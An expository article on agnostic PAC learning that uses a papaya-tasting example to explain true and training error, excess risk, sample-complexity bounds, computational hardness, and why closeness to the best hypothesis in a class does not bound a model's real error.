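# Agnostic PAC learning: what closeness to the best hypothesis in a class says about a model's real error

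## What are true error, training error and generalization?

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how a program can infer a general rule from a finite number of examples, and how far to trust that rule. It began in Russia in the 1960s and gained a wide following in the 1990s along with the support vector machine, a method for sorting data into categories (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, *Statistical Learning Theory*, 2008). A separate tradition in computer science grew out of Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of learning, now called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The standard textbook account merges the two. Agnostic PAC learning compares a learned rule with the best rule in a fixed collection, without assuming that the collection contains a good one.

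An agnostic PAC guarantee concerns the gap between a model's true error and that of the best hypothesis in the class. It doesn't limit how large the best hypothesis's error can be. Researchers use overlapping names for the several error rates involved.

### Examples, hypotheses and learners

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) starts with a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to predict from a papaya's color and softness whether it will taste good. The newcomer buys m papayas, tastes them, and records the color, softness and taste of each. Each papaya is one example, with an input x (its color and softness) and a label y (1 for tasty, 0 for not tasty). The m examples form the training sample S. A hypothesis h, which practitioners usually call a model, is any rule that assigns a label to every possible input. A learner is a procedure that takes a sample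 and returns a hypothesis.

The theory assumes that every example is drawn independently from a single probability distribution D over pairs of input and label. The learner has access to D only through the sample. The theory is called "agnostic" because D can be any distribution, whereas classical statistics usually assumes that the distribution belongs to a known family.

D covers labels as well as inputs because the same input can have different labels. Two papayas of the same color and softness may taste different. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf trace this randomness to two causes. People sometimes mislabel data, for example by marking a genuine email as spam. Categories can also overlap. If 60% of people who are 1.70 meters tall are men, anyone who guesses sex from that height alone will be wrong at least 40% of the time, however many examples they have studied.

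The definitions and bounds below all assume that examples are sampled independently from one fixed distribution, which is a strong assumption. It is reasonable for images of handwritten digits collected from many writers. It fails in drug discovery, where laboratory tests are expensive and chemists choose which compounds to test, so the labeled compounds are not a random sample. It also fails when the distribution changes between training and use.

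### True error and training error

A loss function puts a cost on each prediction. For classification the simplest choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. (Predicting a number, such as a temperature, calls for something else, often the squared difference.) The true error of h, also known as its risk, is its expected loss on a fresh example from D. With 0-1 loss this is just the probability of a wrong label:

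L_D(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y], for (x, y) drawn from D.

The training error, or empirical risk, is the average loss on the sample:

L_S(h) = (number of examples in S that h labels wrongly) / m.

Someone buying a papaya cares about the true error, but nobody can compute it without knowing D. The training error can be found by counting mistakes on the training examples, so an obvious strategy is to choose the hypothesis with the lowest training error. This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM).

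If the candidate hypotheses are unrestricted, ERM can fail completely. Suppose that color and softness determine taste, and that exactly half of all papayas are tasty. A rule could return the recorded verdict for any papaya whose color and softness exactly match one in the sample, and answer "not tasty" for all others. Its training error is 0 on every sample, but its true error is 1/2, the same as tossing a coin, because a new papaya will practically never match an old one exactly and so the rule misses all the tasty ones. This is an extreme case of overfitting, in which a hypothesis fits the sample closely but predicts badly outside it.

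The usual remedy is to fix a hypothesis class H before looking at any data and let ERM choose only from H. For the papayas, H might contain every rule of the form "tasty if the color and softness both fall within certain ranges". Each such rule is a rectangle on a chart of the two features. Prior knowledge about the problem guides the choice of H.

### Two benchmarks

The best-in-class error, L*, is the lowest true error of any hypothesis in H. If no hypothesis attains a lowest value, L* is the infimum, which the errors can approach but not reach. L* depends on H and D but not on the sample.

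The Bayes error is the lowest true error of any predictor whatever, inside H or outside it. Write η(x) for the probability that the label is 1 given the input x. The best possible rule answers 1 wherever η(x) is at least 1/2 and 0 elsewhere, so at each input it errs with the smaller of the two probabilities η(x) and 1 − η(x). Averaging over inputs, as Krishnamurthy does in the lecture notes *Agnostic Learning and Bias-Complexity tradeoffs* (2017), gives

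Bayes error = E[min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}].

L* is never lower than the Bayes error, and it is higher whenever no rule in H has an error close to that of the best possible rule.

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf work through a case in which every input has label 1 with probability 0.9. The best rule always answers 1, and its error, the Bayes error, is 0.1. The nearest-neighbor rule gives a new input the label of the closest training example. It is wrong when the two labels differ, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Its training error is 0 because every training example is its own nearest neighbor. Even with more data, the true error stays near 0.18 and the training error stays at 0.

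### Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed hypothesis

Training error is still a good estimate of true error when someone chooses the hypothesis before drawing the sample. Suppose a friend on the island proposes a rule for papayas, and the newcomer then checks it on m papayas. Each check yields a loss of 0 or 1, the checks are independent, and each loss has expected value L_D(h). The training error is the average of these m losses.

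The law of large numbers guarantees that such an average approaches its expected value as m grows, but it gives no figure for any particular m. Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, proved bounds on how far a sum of independent, bounded random quantities is likely to stray from its mean. For 0-1 loss and a fixed h the result is

P(|L_S(h) − L_D(h)| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²),

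where the probability is over the random draw of the sample. To make the right-hand side at most δ, it is enough to have m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05 this comes to 737.8. So 738 examples put the training error within 0.05 of the true error with 95% confidence.

That calculation doesn't depend on the problem, so the required number of examples is the same for papayas and for medical scans, for a rule with two features and for one with two million, and for every distribution D. Increasing precision takes more additional examples than increasing confidence. Going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the requirement from 738 examples to 1,060, while halving the margin to 0.025 at 95% confidence raises it to 2,952.

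The 95% applies to the sampling procedure. If many people each drew their own 738 papayas to check the same rule, at most about one in twenty of them would get a training error more than 0.05 away from the rule's true error. Someone who draws one of those misleading samples cannot tell from the sample itself that it is misleading.

### Why the inequality fails for a hypothesis chosen from the data

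The inequality requires a rule chosen beforehand, so it no longer applies when a learner uses the sample to pick the rule. With 738 examples, the memorizing rule has a training error of 0 and a true error of 0.5. This gap is ten times the supposed margin, and it occurs on every sample rather than on one in twenty.

The argument fails when the sample is used to choose h, because the m losses can then no longer be treated as independent draws with expected value L_D(h). Each example has already helped select a rule that does well on that example, so the losses tend to be too low. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) explains that the law of large numbers applies to any one hypothesis fixed in advance, whereas a learning algorithm may return different hypotheses for different samples.

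Choosing a rule by its training error can make that error misleadingly low even when no rule memorizes the data. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, unrelated to the inputs, so that every rule has a true error of exactly 0.5. Take a thousand rules, each of which labels inputs by its own coin flips, made in advance. For any one rule, 738 examples will very probably give a training error between 0.45 and 0.55. But the samples that give a misleading training error differ from rule to rule, so there is about a 97% chance that at least one of the thousand has a training error below 0.45. When that happens, ERM returns such a rule, which looks better than chance even though its true error is 0.5.

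Two broad approaches avoid this difficulty. One is to measure the chosen model's error on examples that played no part in choosing it, so that Hoeffding's inequality applies again. The other, called uniform convergence, is to prove a bound that holds for all the hypotheses in H at once, and therefore for whichever one the learner picks.

### Three meanings of "generalization"

In the literature, "generalization" refers to at least three different quantities, and "generalization error" can mean any of them. The word "generalization" should refer to going from the sample to new cases.

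Some authors use "generalization error" to mean the true error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David treat "generalization error", "risk" and "true error" as synonyms, and *Representation Gap* (2026), a paper on the geometry of neural networks, defines generalization error as expected loss. Others, as in *Energy-Guided Learning for Heat Equation with Noisy Source* (2026), use it to mean the difference between training and true error, which is less ambiguously called the generalization gap. *Risk comparison theorems and application to deep learning of diffusion coefficients* (2026) defines generalization error as the expected loss of the learned predictor minus that of a reference predictor, which is a kind of excess risk. In agnostic PAC learning, excess risk is the learned model's true error minus L*.

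The verb "generalize" also has more than one meaning. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf say a classifier generalizes well when the gap between its training error and true error is small, and they warn that such a classifier may still have a large error. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, say an algorithm generalizes if the true error of its output is small, yet they use "generalization error" for the gap. The meaning of "excess risk" varies too, since some papers, including the one on the heat equation, measure it from the best possible predictor instead of the best one in H.

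A made-up model shows how far apart the quantities can lie.

| Quantity | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | L_S(h) | 0.02 |
| True error | L_D(h) | 0.12 |
| Best-in-class error | L* | 0.10 |
| Generalization gap | L_D(h) − L_S(h) | 0.10 |
| Excess risk | L_D(h) − L* | 0.02 |

This model does well on excess risk, because no hypothesis in H would do much better, but poorly on the gap, because its true error is six times its training error. Whether a true error of 0.12 is acceptable depends on the use, not on the excess risk or the gap.

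The gap can be five times the excess risk because the learned model fits the sample much better than the best hypothesis in H does. In the decomposition given in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026), excess risk equals, on average over samples, the generalization gap plus the training error of the learned model minus the training error of the best hypothesis. The best hypothesis depends on D and not on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it, and on a large sample its training error will be close to its true error of 0.10. The difference in training errors is then about 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08, and adding this to the gap of 0.10 gives the excess risk of 0.02. Most of the learned model's advantage on the sample comes from fitting noise, which widens the gap but does little harm to the predictions.

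A rule can have a small generalization gap and a large excess risk. Suppose half the papayas on an island are tasty and the rule calls every papaya tasty. Its true error is 0.50 and its training error might be 0.49, a gap of only 0.01. If the best rectangle has an error of 0.10, the rule's excess risk is 0.40. A model can also be nearly useless despite a small excess risk. If color and softness have little to do with taste, the best rectangle might err 45% of the time and the learner might find one that errs 46% of the time, which is an excess risk of 0.01.

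A small true error, by contrast, limits both the gap and the excess risk. Each equals L_D(h) minus a number that cannot be negative, so neither can exceed L_D(h). A model with a small true error can still do much worse than the best hypothesis in H. For example, it may err once in a hundred cases while some hypothesis in H errs once in ten thousand.

Rearranging the definitions gives two routes to the true error:

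L_D(h) = L_S(h) + generalization gap = L* + excess risk.

In the example these are 0.02 + 0.10 and 0.10 + 0.02. Anyone with the training data can compute L_S(h), so a bound on the gap gives them a bound on the true error. To get one from a bound on the excess risk, they also need an upper bound on L*, which depends on the unknown D.

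## What does agnostic PAC learning promise?

If a hypothesis class is agnostically PAC learnable, some learner can keep its excess risk small, with high probability, on examples from any distribution.

### The definition and its quantifiers

Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, gives the definition in its standard form. A learner A agnostically PAC learns a hypothesis class H if there is a function m(ε, δ) such that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution D and every sample size of at least m(ε, δ),

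P(L_D(A(S)) ≤ L* + ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

A(S) is the hypothesis that A returns after training on the sample S. The probability is over the draw of S and any random choices A makes. ε is the tolerated excess risk (the "approximately" in the name), and δ is the tolerated chance of failure (the "probably"). "Correct" means as good as the best hypothesis in H.

The order of the clauses matters. The function m(ε, δ) comes before D, so a single sample size must be large enough for every distribution, and a single learner must cope with all of them. For a finite class and 0-1 loss, Sutherland shows that ERM meets the definition with

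m(ε, δ) = (2/ε²)·ln((|H| + 1)/δ),

where |H| is the number of hypotheses. For a thousand rules, with ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 7,924 examples. The newcomer on the island can work that out before buying a single papaya. If one of the thousand rules is perfect, ERM will very probably return a rule that errs at most 5% of the time. If the labels are fair coin flips, ERM returns a useless rule with an excess risk of 0, and the guarantee still holds.

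Sutherland points out that such a strict definition is attractive because the user chooses H and the loss and can count the examples, and so can be sure that the guarantee applies to the problem at hand. But m(ε, δ) has to cover the worst distribution, and an easy problem may need far fewer examples. If the sample size could depend on D, more classes would be learnable, but nobody could tell from ε and δ alone when to stop collecting data.

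### The realizable definition

Valiant's original definition of 1984 covers fewer distributions and guarantees more. A distribution is realizable by H if some hypothesis in H has a true error of 0. A learner PAC learns H in Valiant's sense if, for every realizable distribution and every sample size of at least m(ε, δ),

P(L_D(A(S)) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

The realizable PAC guarantee bounds the true error itself. Every agnostic learner for H also satisfies this guarantee, because L* = 0 whenever D is realizable.

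| | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions covered | Those for which some hypothesis in H never errs | All |
| Guarantee on the true error | At most ε | At most L* + ε |
| Best possible sample size, up to a constant factor | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² |

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) gives these sample sizes. Here d is the VC dimension of H, the size of the largest set of points that H can label in every possible way. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes ten times as many examples in the realizable case and a hundred times as many in the agnostic case.

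Data can refute realizability but cannot confirm it. A perfect hypothesis makes no mistakes on any sample, so if no hypothesis in H fits the sample, H contains no perfect one. Finding a hypothesis that fits doesn't show that H contains a perfect one, because a hypothesis that errs once in ten thousand cases will usually fit a few hundred examples too. If the newcomer sometimes writes down the wrong taste, no rule has a true error of 0, so the realizable guarantee no longer applies. The agnostic guarantee still does, with the recording mistakes counted in L*.

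### Haussler's model and the touchstone class

David Haussler introduced the model behind the agnostic definition in 1992. According to *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, 1994), Haussler used decision theory and uniform convergence to generalize Valiant's model, and studied only statistical questions, such as how many examples a learner needs. Kearns and colleagues adopted most of his model and asked which problems a learner can solve in a reasonable amount of computing time. They chose the word "agnostic", whose root means "not known", for a setting in which the learner's designer may know nothing about the process that produces the labels. They still assumed that examples are independent.

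A mismatch between theory and practice motivated agnostic PAC learning. Valiant's model assumes that a function from a known class produces the labels, but people who applied machine learning usually made no such assumption and searched a limited class for the best approximation they could find. Kearns and colleagues write that without this assumption, "nearness to the target may be impossible or undefined", so theorists need a new standard of success. Nearness is impossible if the true labeling function is too complicated for any hypothesis in the class to approximate, and undefined if the labels are partly random, because then there is no labeling function.

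The touchstone class is a set of functions whose best member serves as the standard. The learner must return a hypothesis whose expected loss is at most ε above that of the best touchstone function. It may search a larger hypothesis class than the touchstone class, which can make the search easier. For example, in Valiant's model, efficient algorithms can learn k-term DNF formulas (ORs of k conjunctions) if they may return a richer kind of formula. Later authors mostly write H for the touchstone class and call a learner improper if it may return a predictor outside H.

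Kearns and colleagues acknowledged that a relative standard has limits, since even the best approximation in the class may have a significant error when the target is too complex.

### Why no learner can promise a small error everywhere

No predictor has a true error below 0.5 when the labels are fair coin flips, so an absolute guarantee of small error cannot hold for every distribution. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that it cannot hold even for every distribution on which some rule predicts perfectly.

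In Sutherland's version, if a class H has VC dimension at least 2m, then for every learner there is a distribution, realizable by H, on which the learner's true error after m examples exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

1. Take 2m inputs that H can label in every possible way, and let D draw inputs uniformly from them. Choose each input's label by a fair coin flip, then keep it fixed.
2. A sample of m examples covers at most half of these inputs. A fresh example is therefore one that the learner has not seen with probability at least 1/2.
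3. The sample carries no information about the label of an unseen input, so the learner's prediction there is wrong with probability 1/2. Averaged over all labelings, the expected true error is at least 1/4.
4. At least one particular labeling must therefore give an expected error of at least 1/4. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, an average that high leaves at most a 6/7 chance of an error of 1/8 or less.

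Now let H be the class of all rules on an infinite set of inputs. Its VC dimension is infinite, so the theorem applies at every sample size, and no learner has a finite m(ε, δ) for small ε and δ. The hard distribution depends on the learner and on m, so there may be no single distribution on which a given learner keeps failing as m grows.

Valiant avoided the theorem's conclusion by restricting both H and the distributions. Haussler and Kearns and colleagues kept the restriction on H but allowed every distribution, and gave up an absolute bound on the error. A user who picks a class H still hopes that some hypothesis in it has low error, but the agnostic guarantee holds even if none does.

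Sutherland connects the theorem to David Hume's problem of induction, the question of what justifies inferring the future from the past. The theory of VC dimension cannot determine which H to choose. Reversing every hypothesis's predictions on some fixed set of inputs leaves the VC dimension of H unchanged, although the new hypotheses may look much stranger than the old ones. But Sutherland also warns against reading too much into the theorem, because it concerns the worst possible distribution, and people know from experience that some classes work better than others on the problems they meet.

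### Why agnostic learning is hard to compute

A sample may contain enough information to find a good hypothesis, but finding it may take too long. Kearns and colleagues gave strong evidence that this happens even with very simple classes. They first showed that agnostic learning is essentially the same problem as disagreement minimization, which means finding the hypothesis in H that makes the fewest mistakes on a given list of labeled examples.

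An efficient method for minimizing disagreements gives an efficient agnostic learner, as long as the VC dimension is not too large, because the learner can draw a sample and use the method to run ERM on it. For the converse, suppose D picks uniformly from any list of m labeled examples in which no input appears with two different labels, and the agnostic learner runs with ε below 1/m. Each mistake on the list adds 1/m to the true error, so a hypothesis within ε of the best cannot make more mistakes than the best.

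Kearns and Li had earlier linked disagreement minimization to learning with malicious errors, a version of Valiant's model in which each example has some fixed probability of coming from an adversary. An efficient agnostic learner would yield an efficient learner that still works when an adversary supplies a share of the examples proportional to ε. Researchers had found such error-tolerant learners only for very limited classes, so Kearns and colleagues saw the connection as a bad sign for efficient agnostic learning.

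They proved a sharper result for conjunctions, which are rules such as "soft and orange and not bruised". No efficient algorithm can agnostically learn conjunctions and return a conjunction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms exist for a wide range of problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. The proof starts from one such problem, minimum set cover, where the goal is to find the fewest sets in a given collection that together contain every object.

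Kearns and colleagues assign a yes/no variable to each set, so that choosing variables for a conjunction amounts to choosing sets. For each object, they construct a negative example in which the variables of the sets containing that object are 0 and all others are 1. A conjunction of plain variables rejects this example only if one of the chosen sets contains the object. For each set, they construct a positive example whose only 0 is at that set's variable, so the conjunction makes one mistake for each set chosen. The distribution gives the negative examples much more weight than these positive ones, and it puts half its total weight on another positive example, all 1s, which any conjunction with a negated variable would get wrong. The best conjunction then corresponds to the smallest cover, and for small enough ε the learner has to find it.

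The labels in this construction all come from a short formula, and the result holds even if the learner knows the formula. The learner then has all the information it needs, so the obstacle is optimization.

This proof applies only to learners that must output a conjunction. Kearns and colleagues covered improper learners with a different argument. For any DNF formula of moderate size, some conjunction predicts its values slightly better than chance. An agnostic learner for conjunctions would find a predictor almost as good, and boosting could combine many such weak predictors into an accurate one. Agnostic learning of conjunctions is thus at least as hard as learning DNF formulas in Valiant's model.

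Later researchers strengthened these results, especially for halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proved that it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that is right on 51% of the examples even when some conjunction is right on 99%. *Agnostic Learning of Disjunctions on Symmetric Distributions* (2014) reported that the strong hardness results for conjunctions still applied mainly to learners that must return hypotheses of a restricted form. Tiegel's *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (2022) proved that agnostically learning halfspaces is hard even for learners that may return any predictor, assuming that certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids are hard.

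Assumptions about the inputs help somewhat. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) describes a polynomial-fitting method that learns halfspaces agnostically when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. For a fixed ε, its running time is polynomial in the number of dimensions, but the exponent grows like 1/ε². Tiegel's results imply that little improvement on this running time is possible.

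For conjunctions on arbitrary inputs, the running times remain exponential. Learning disjunctions is an equivalent problem, and *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications* (2025) gives an algorithm for it whose running time is exponential in roughly the cube root of the number of variables n. *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions* (2025) explains that several earlier approaches could not get below a running time exponential in √n. With a million variables, leaving aside constants and logarithms, the exponent is about 100 for the faster algorithm and 1,000 for the earlier approaches, so even the faster algorithm is still far too slow.

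Hardness theorems of this kind concern worst cases, but Van Rooij and colleagues used a related one to argue that AI systems with anything like a human mind are out of reach for decades. Sutherland objects that such a theorem proves only that each efficient learner fails on some distributions. It does not establish whether human-like behavior is among them.

### How many examples the best learners need

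Ignoring computing time, theorists now know how many examples agnostic learning takes, up to a constant factor. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) trace the history in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*. Early work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis and by Haussler showed that ERM needs at most about (d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples. In 1994, Talagrand's sharper techniques removed the ln(1/ε) factor, so the upper bound matched the known lower bound.

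The lower bound comes from distributions whose labels are nearly fair coin flips. A learner needs many examples of the same input to tell which label is more likely, and guessing wrong noticeably raises its risk. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2018) calculated the constant in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*. When m is much larger than d, every learner has some distribution on which its expected excess risk is at least about 0.17·√(d/m). Rectangles on a chart have a VC dimension of d = 4, so with m = 10,000 papayas the bound is about 0.003.

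These rates describe the worst value of L*. When L* is small, a learner can do better, because the training error of a hypothesis that rarely errs fluctuates less from sample to sample. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi established lower bounds in 1996 from which it follows that, for every learner, the excess risk can be as large as a constant times

√(L*(d + ln(1/δ))/m) + (d + ln(1/δ))/m.

When L* = 0, only the second term remains, giving the realizable rate. When L* is large, the first term dominates and gives the usual agnostic rate.

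Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, proved that no proper learner (one that always returns a member of H), including ERM, can match this formula. Over a wide range of L*, every proper learner falls short of it by a factor of √ln(1/L*) on some problem. This factor is modest, about 2.1 at L* = 0.01.

Hanneke and colleagues also built an improper learner that avoids it. The learner looks for two nearly optimal hypotheses that disagree on many inputs. Exactly one of them is wrong wherever they disagree, so a large share of their mistakes falls on those inputs and they err less often elsewhere. The learner repeats the search on the inputs where they agree until the remaining problem is easy, then trains one hypothesis for all the inputs where a pair disagreed and another for the rest. If no such pair exists, all the nearly optimal hypotheses agree on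 most inputs and ERM is already accurate enough.

Their bound still had an extra factor of ln⁵(m/d) in its second term, about 200,000 for d = 10 and m = 1,000,000 examples. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy removed this factor in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (August 2026), matching the lower bound at every value of L*.

| Learner | Excess risk, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| ERM | √(L*(d·ln(1/L*) + ln(1/δ))/m) + (d·ln(m/d) + ln(1/δ))/m |
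| Hanneke and colleagues | √(L*(d + ln(1/δ))/m) + ln⁵(m/d)·(d + ln(1/δ))/m |
| Mathiasen and colleagues | √(L*(d + ln(1/δ))/m) + (d + ln(1/δ))/m |

The learner of Mathiasen and colleagues starts from a rule that predicts one hidden label from the inputs and all the other labels. When each label in a sample is hidden in turn, the rule makes only slightly more mistakes in total than the best hypothesis in H makes on that sample. The learner applies this rule to longer and longer initial stretches of the first two-thirds of the data and averages the predictions. It then uses the last third to choose a threshold that turns the average into a yes or no. The final predictor generally lies outside H, and the learner doesn't need L* or δ as input.

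Other papers extend these results to more general settings. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) gives the optimal excess risk at every fixed L* for problems with more than two labels, and includes a computer-checked proof of its main theorems. Zou extends the worst-case rate of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² to classes whose hypotheses give no answer on some inputs, such as those near the boundary between two categories. ERM can fail for such classes, so Zou uses a different learner.

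### The unknown L* and the size of the constant

Mathiasen and colleagues bound the true error by L* plus a constant times the formula above, so the unknown L* appears both in front and under the square root. Because an error rate cannot exceed 1, replacing the L* under the root by 1 still gives a valid, if looser, bound on the excess risk. Replacing the L* in front by 1 makes the bound on the true error larger than 1, and therefore vacuous.

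The constant is also enormous. Mathiasen and colleagues give it as 7·10⁸, or as 2·10⁸ in a variant with ln(48/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). For d = 10, L* = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, even the variant needs about 2.7·10¹⁹ examples to guarantee an excess risk of at most 0.05. An older bound for ERM in Sutherland's notes, which has a worse rate but small constants, needs about 1.5 million examples for the same guarantee, whatever L* is. The 2026 theorem settles how the excess risk scales with d, m, δ and L*, but it is of no use for calculating how much data to collect.

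### Labels without randomness

In the "agnostic PAC model" that Kearns and colleagues defined, an arbitrary but fixed function assigns the labels, so the same input always has the same label. The usual modern definition also allows random labels. In November 2026, Ben-David and colleagues revisited fixed labels and studied how much they help. Fixed labels make the Bayes error 0, but L* can still be large because the labeling function may not be in H.

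The number of examples needed depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which any two of its hypotheses disagree. If K is finite, about K^(1/3)/ε examples are enough, for a fixed VC dimension and confidence level and ignoring logarithmic factors. Earlier work had achieved K/ε. Ben-David and colleagues also constructed classes for which the new rate is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors. If K is infinite, as it is for rectangles on a continuous chart, the number of examples grows like 1/ε² in the worst case, as it does with random labels.

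Their learner returns the recorded label for any input that appeared in the sample and uses the ERM hypothesis for any other input. Memorization helps here, though it was useless in the papaya example, because the hypotheses differ on at most K inputs, many of which may appear again, and a recorded label is always correct.

For a class of two hypotheses that disagree on at most 1,000 inputs, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 28,400 examples are enough by one explicit bound. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to both hypotheses gives about 87,600. With either sample size, the guarantee is only that the true error is at most 0.01 above that of the better hypothesis. If both hypotheses are wrong on 30% of cases, the guarantee allows an error of up to 0.31, even if a perfect predictor exists outside the class.

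## Why can a model that is close to the best in its class still be bad?

In the example with two hypotheses, the better one was wrong on 30% of cases, so the agnostic guarantee allowed an error of 31%. Because of examples like this, some researchers say that an agnostic guarantee cannot be used to evaluate a trained model.

### The argument from an unknown distribution

Zheng, Sang and colleagues (2019) make the argument briefly in the background of *A Generalization Theory based on Independent and Task-Identically Distributed Assumption*. Because the data distribution D is usually unknown, they write, a bound on the excess risk is "not adequate to evaluate the actual generalization performance" of a hypothesis, meaning its performance on unseen data. They add that later theories instead used uniform convergence to bound the generalization gap.

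Their conclusion is right, but not knowing D can't be the whole reason for it. The true error of a hypothesis also depends on D, yet 738 fresh examples are enough to estimate it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever D is. The generalization gap depends on D too, and uniform convergence can bound it without knowledge of D.

The user cannot work out a limit on a model's true error from the agnostic guarantee alone, because the guarantee limits only L_D(h) − L* and the user does not observe L*. If either condition fails, the user can limit the true error. In the realizable case, L* is 0 by assumption, so the guarantee limits the true error to ε even though D is unknown. If the user knows L*, adding ε gives a limit on the true error. For example, an engineer who generates labels from a rule in H and then flips 5% of them at random knows that L* = 0.05, and can be confident that a learner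 with ε = 0.05 will return a hypothesis with a true error of at most 0.10.

L*, the lowest true error in the class, is harder to measure than the true error of a single model. A user can estimate a model's true error by averaging its losses on fresh examples. Nobody has identified the hypothesis that achieves L*, so there are no losses to average. This doesn't rule out estimating L* in some other way.

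Zheng and colleagues define uniform convergence as requiring that, for any hypothesis in H, training error and true error differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Read literally, this is only Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for each fixed hypothesis in every class. Uniform convergence requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two errors differ by at most ε for every hypothesis in H on the same sample.

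It is still reasonable to judge a learning method by a relative standard. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that a method such as ERM takes a hypothesis class as an input alongside the data, so the most one can reasonably ask is that it does as well as possible relative to the class the user supplies. An agnostic guarantee is therefore a reason to trust the method, but Sterkenburg adds that the hypothesis it returns is good in an absolute sense only if the class was good.

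### Two worlds with the same guarantee

Suppose the newcomer on the island measures only the softness x of each papaya, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. H contains the threshold rules "predict 1 if x ≥ t", one for each number t. H is infinite, but its VC dimension is 1, so it is agnostically PAC learnable. The learner runs with ε = 0.05.

In world A, papayas with x ≥ 0.5 are labeled 1 and the others 0, except that a random 5% of labels are flipped. The threshold at 0.5 is the best possible rule, so L* and the Bayes error are both 0.05. The guarantee allows a true error of up to 0.10. Moving the threshold a distance s from 0.5 adds 0.9s to the error, so the learned threshold has to lie between about 0.44 and 0.56.

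In world B there is no noise. The scale divides into 20 equal intervals, and their labels alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. The threshold at 0 labels every papaya 1 and is wrong on the ten intervals labeled 0, so its error is 0.50. Raising t to 0.05 corrects the first interval and lowers the error to 0.45. Raising it to 0.10 mislabels the second interval and returns the error to 0.50. The error keeps alternating between these two values as t rises, so L* = 0.45 and the guarantee allows a true error of up to 0.50.

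| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes error | 0.05 | 0 |
| Best-in-class error L* | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Highest true error the guarantee allows | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Thresholds that satisfy the guarantee | t from about 0.44 to 0.56 | All |

Tossing a coin for each papaya gives a true error of 0.50, which satisfies the guarantee in world B. Using the threshold at 0 without looking at any data also satisfies it. A learner that did this in every world would not be an agnostic PAC learner, because it would fail in world A. The required sample size m(ε, δ) and the wording of the guarantee are the same in both worlds.

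The nearest-neighbor rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, predicts well in world B because it errs only near the 19 points where the label changes. With 1,000 papayas it would err about 1% of the time. In world A it would err about 9.5% of the time, because it copies the flipped labels. Thresholds work better in world A and the nearest-neighbor rule works better in world B, but the newcomer can't tell from the agnostic guarantee for thresholds which world they are in.

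More data would not help, because with ε = 0.001 the guarantee still allows an error of 0.451 in world B. A better learner would not help either, because even the optimal guarantee of Mathiasen and colleagues allows an error of at least L*.

The sample does differ between the two worlds, since with plenty of data the lowest training error of any threshold would be near 0.05 in world A and near 0.45 in world B. To draw a conclusion from that difference, the newcomer needs a bound that links training error to true error for a hypothesis chosen from the data. Uniform convergence provides one.

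### Bayes error, approximation error and excess risk

The true error of any hypothesis h splits into three terms:

L_D(h) = Bayes error + (L* − Bayes error) + (L_D(h) − L*).

The middle term is the approximation error, the extra error from restricting attention to H. The last term is the excess risk, which many authors call the estimation error, and it is the only term that an agnostic guarantee limits. In world A, the threshold at 0.53 has a true error of 0.05 + 0 + 0.027 = 0.077. In world B, the threshold at 0 has a true error of 0 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50.

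More data or a better learner reduces the excess risk, and a different class can reduce the approximation error. To reduce the Bayes error, the newcomer would have to change the problem, for example by recording color as well as softness. The excess risk can be negative if h lies outside H. For example, the nearest-neighbor rule in world B has an excess risk of about −0.44 relative to the thresholds.

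Authors use different names for these terms. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf use "approximation error" as defined here. Sterkenburg uses it for the whole of L*, including the Bayes error, which gives the threshold class in world A an approximation error of 0.05 instead of 0. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use it for the lowest training error in H, minus L*, which is usually negative. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf also say that statisticians call the estimation error "variance" and the approximation error "bias". According to *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), the two pairs are similar but not the same. Strictly defined, bias and variance describe how a learner's predictions behave on average over many samples, usually with squared error, while the approximation error depends on H and D, not on the learner.

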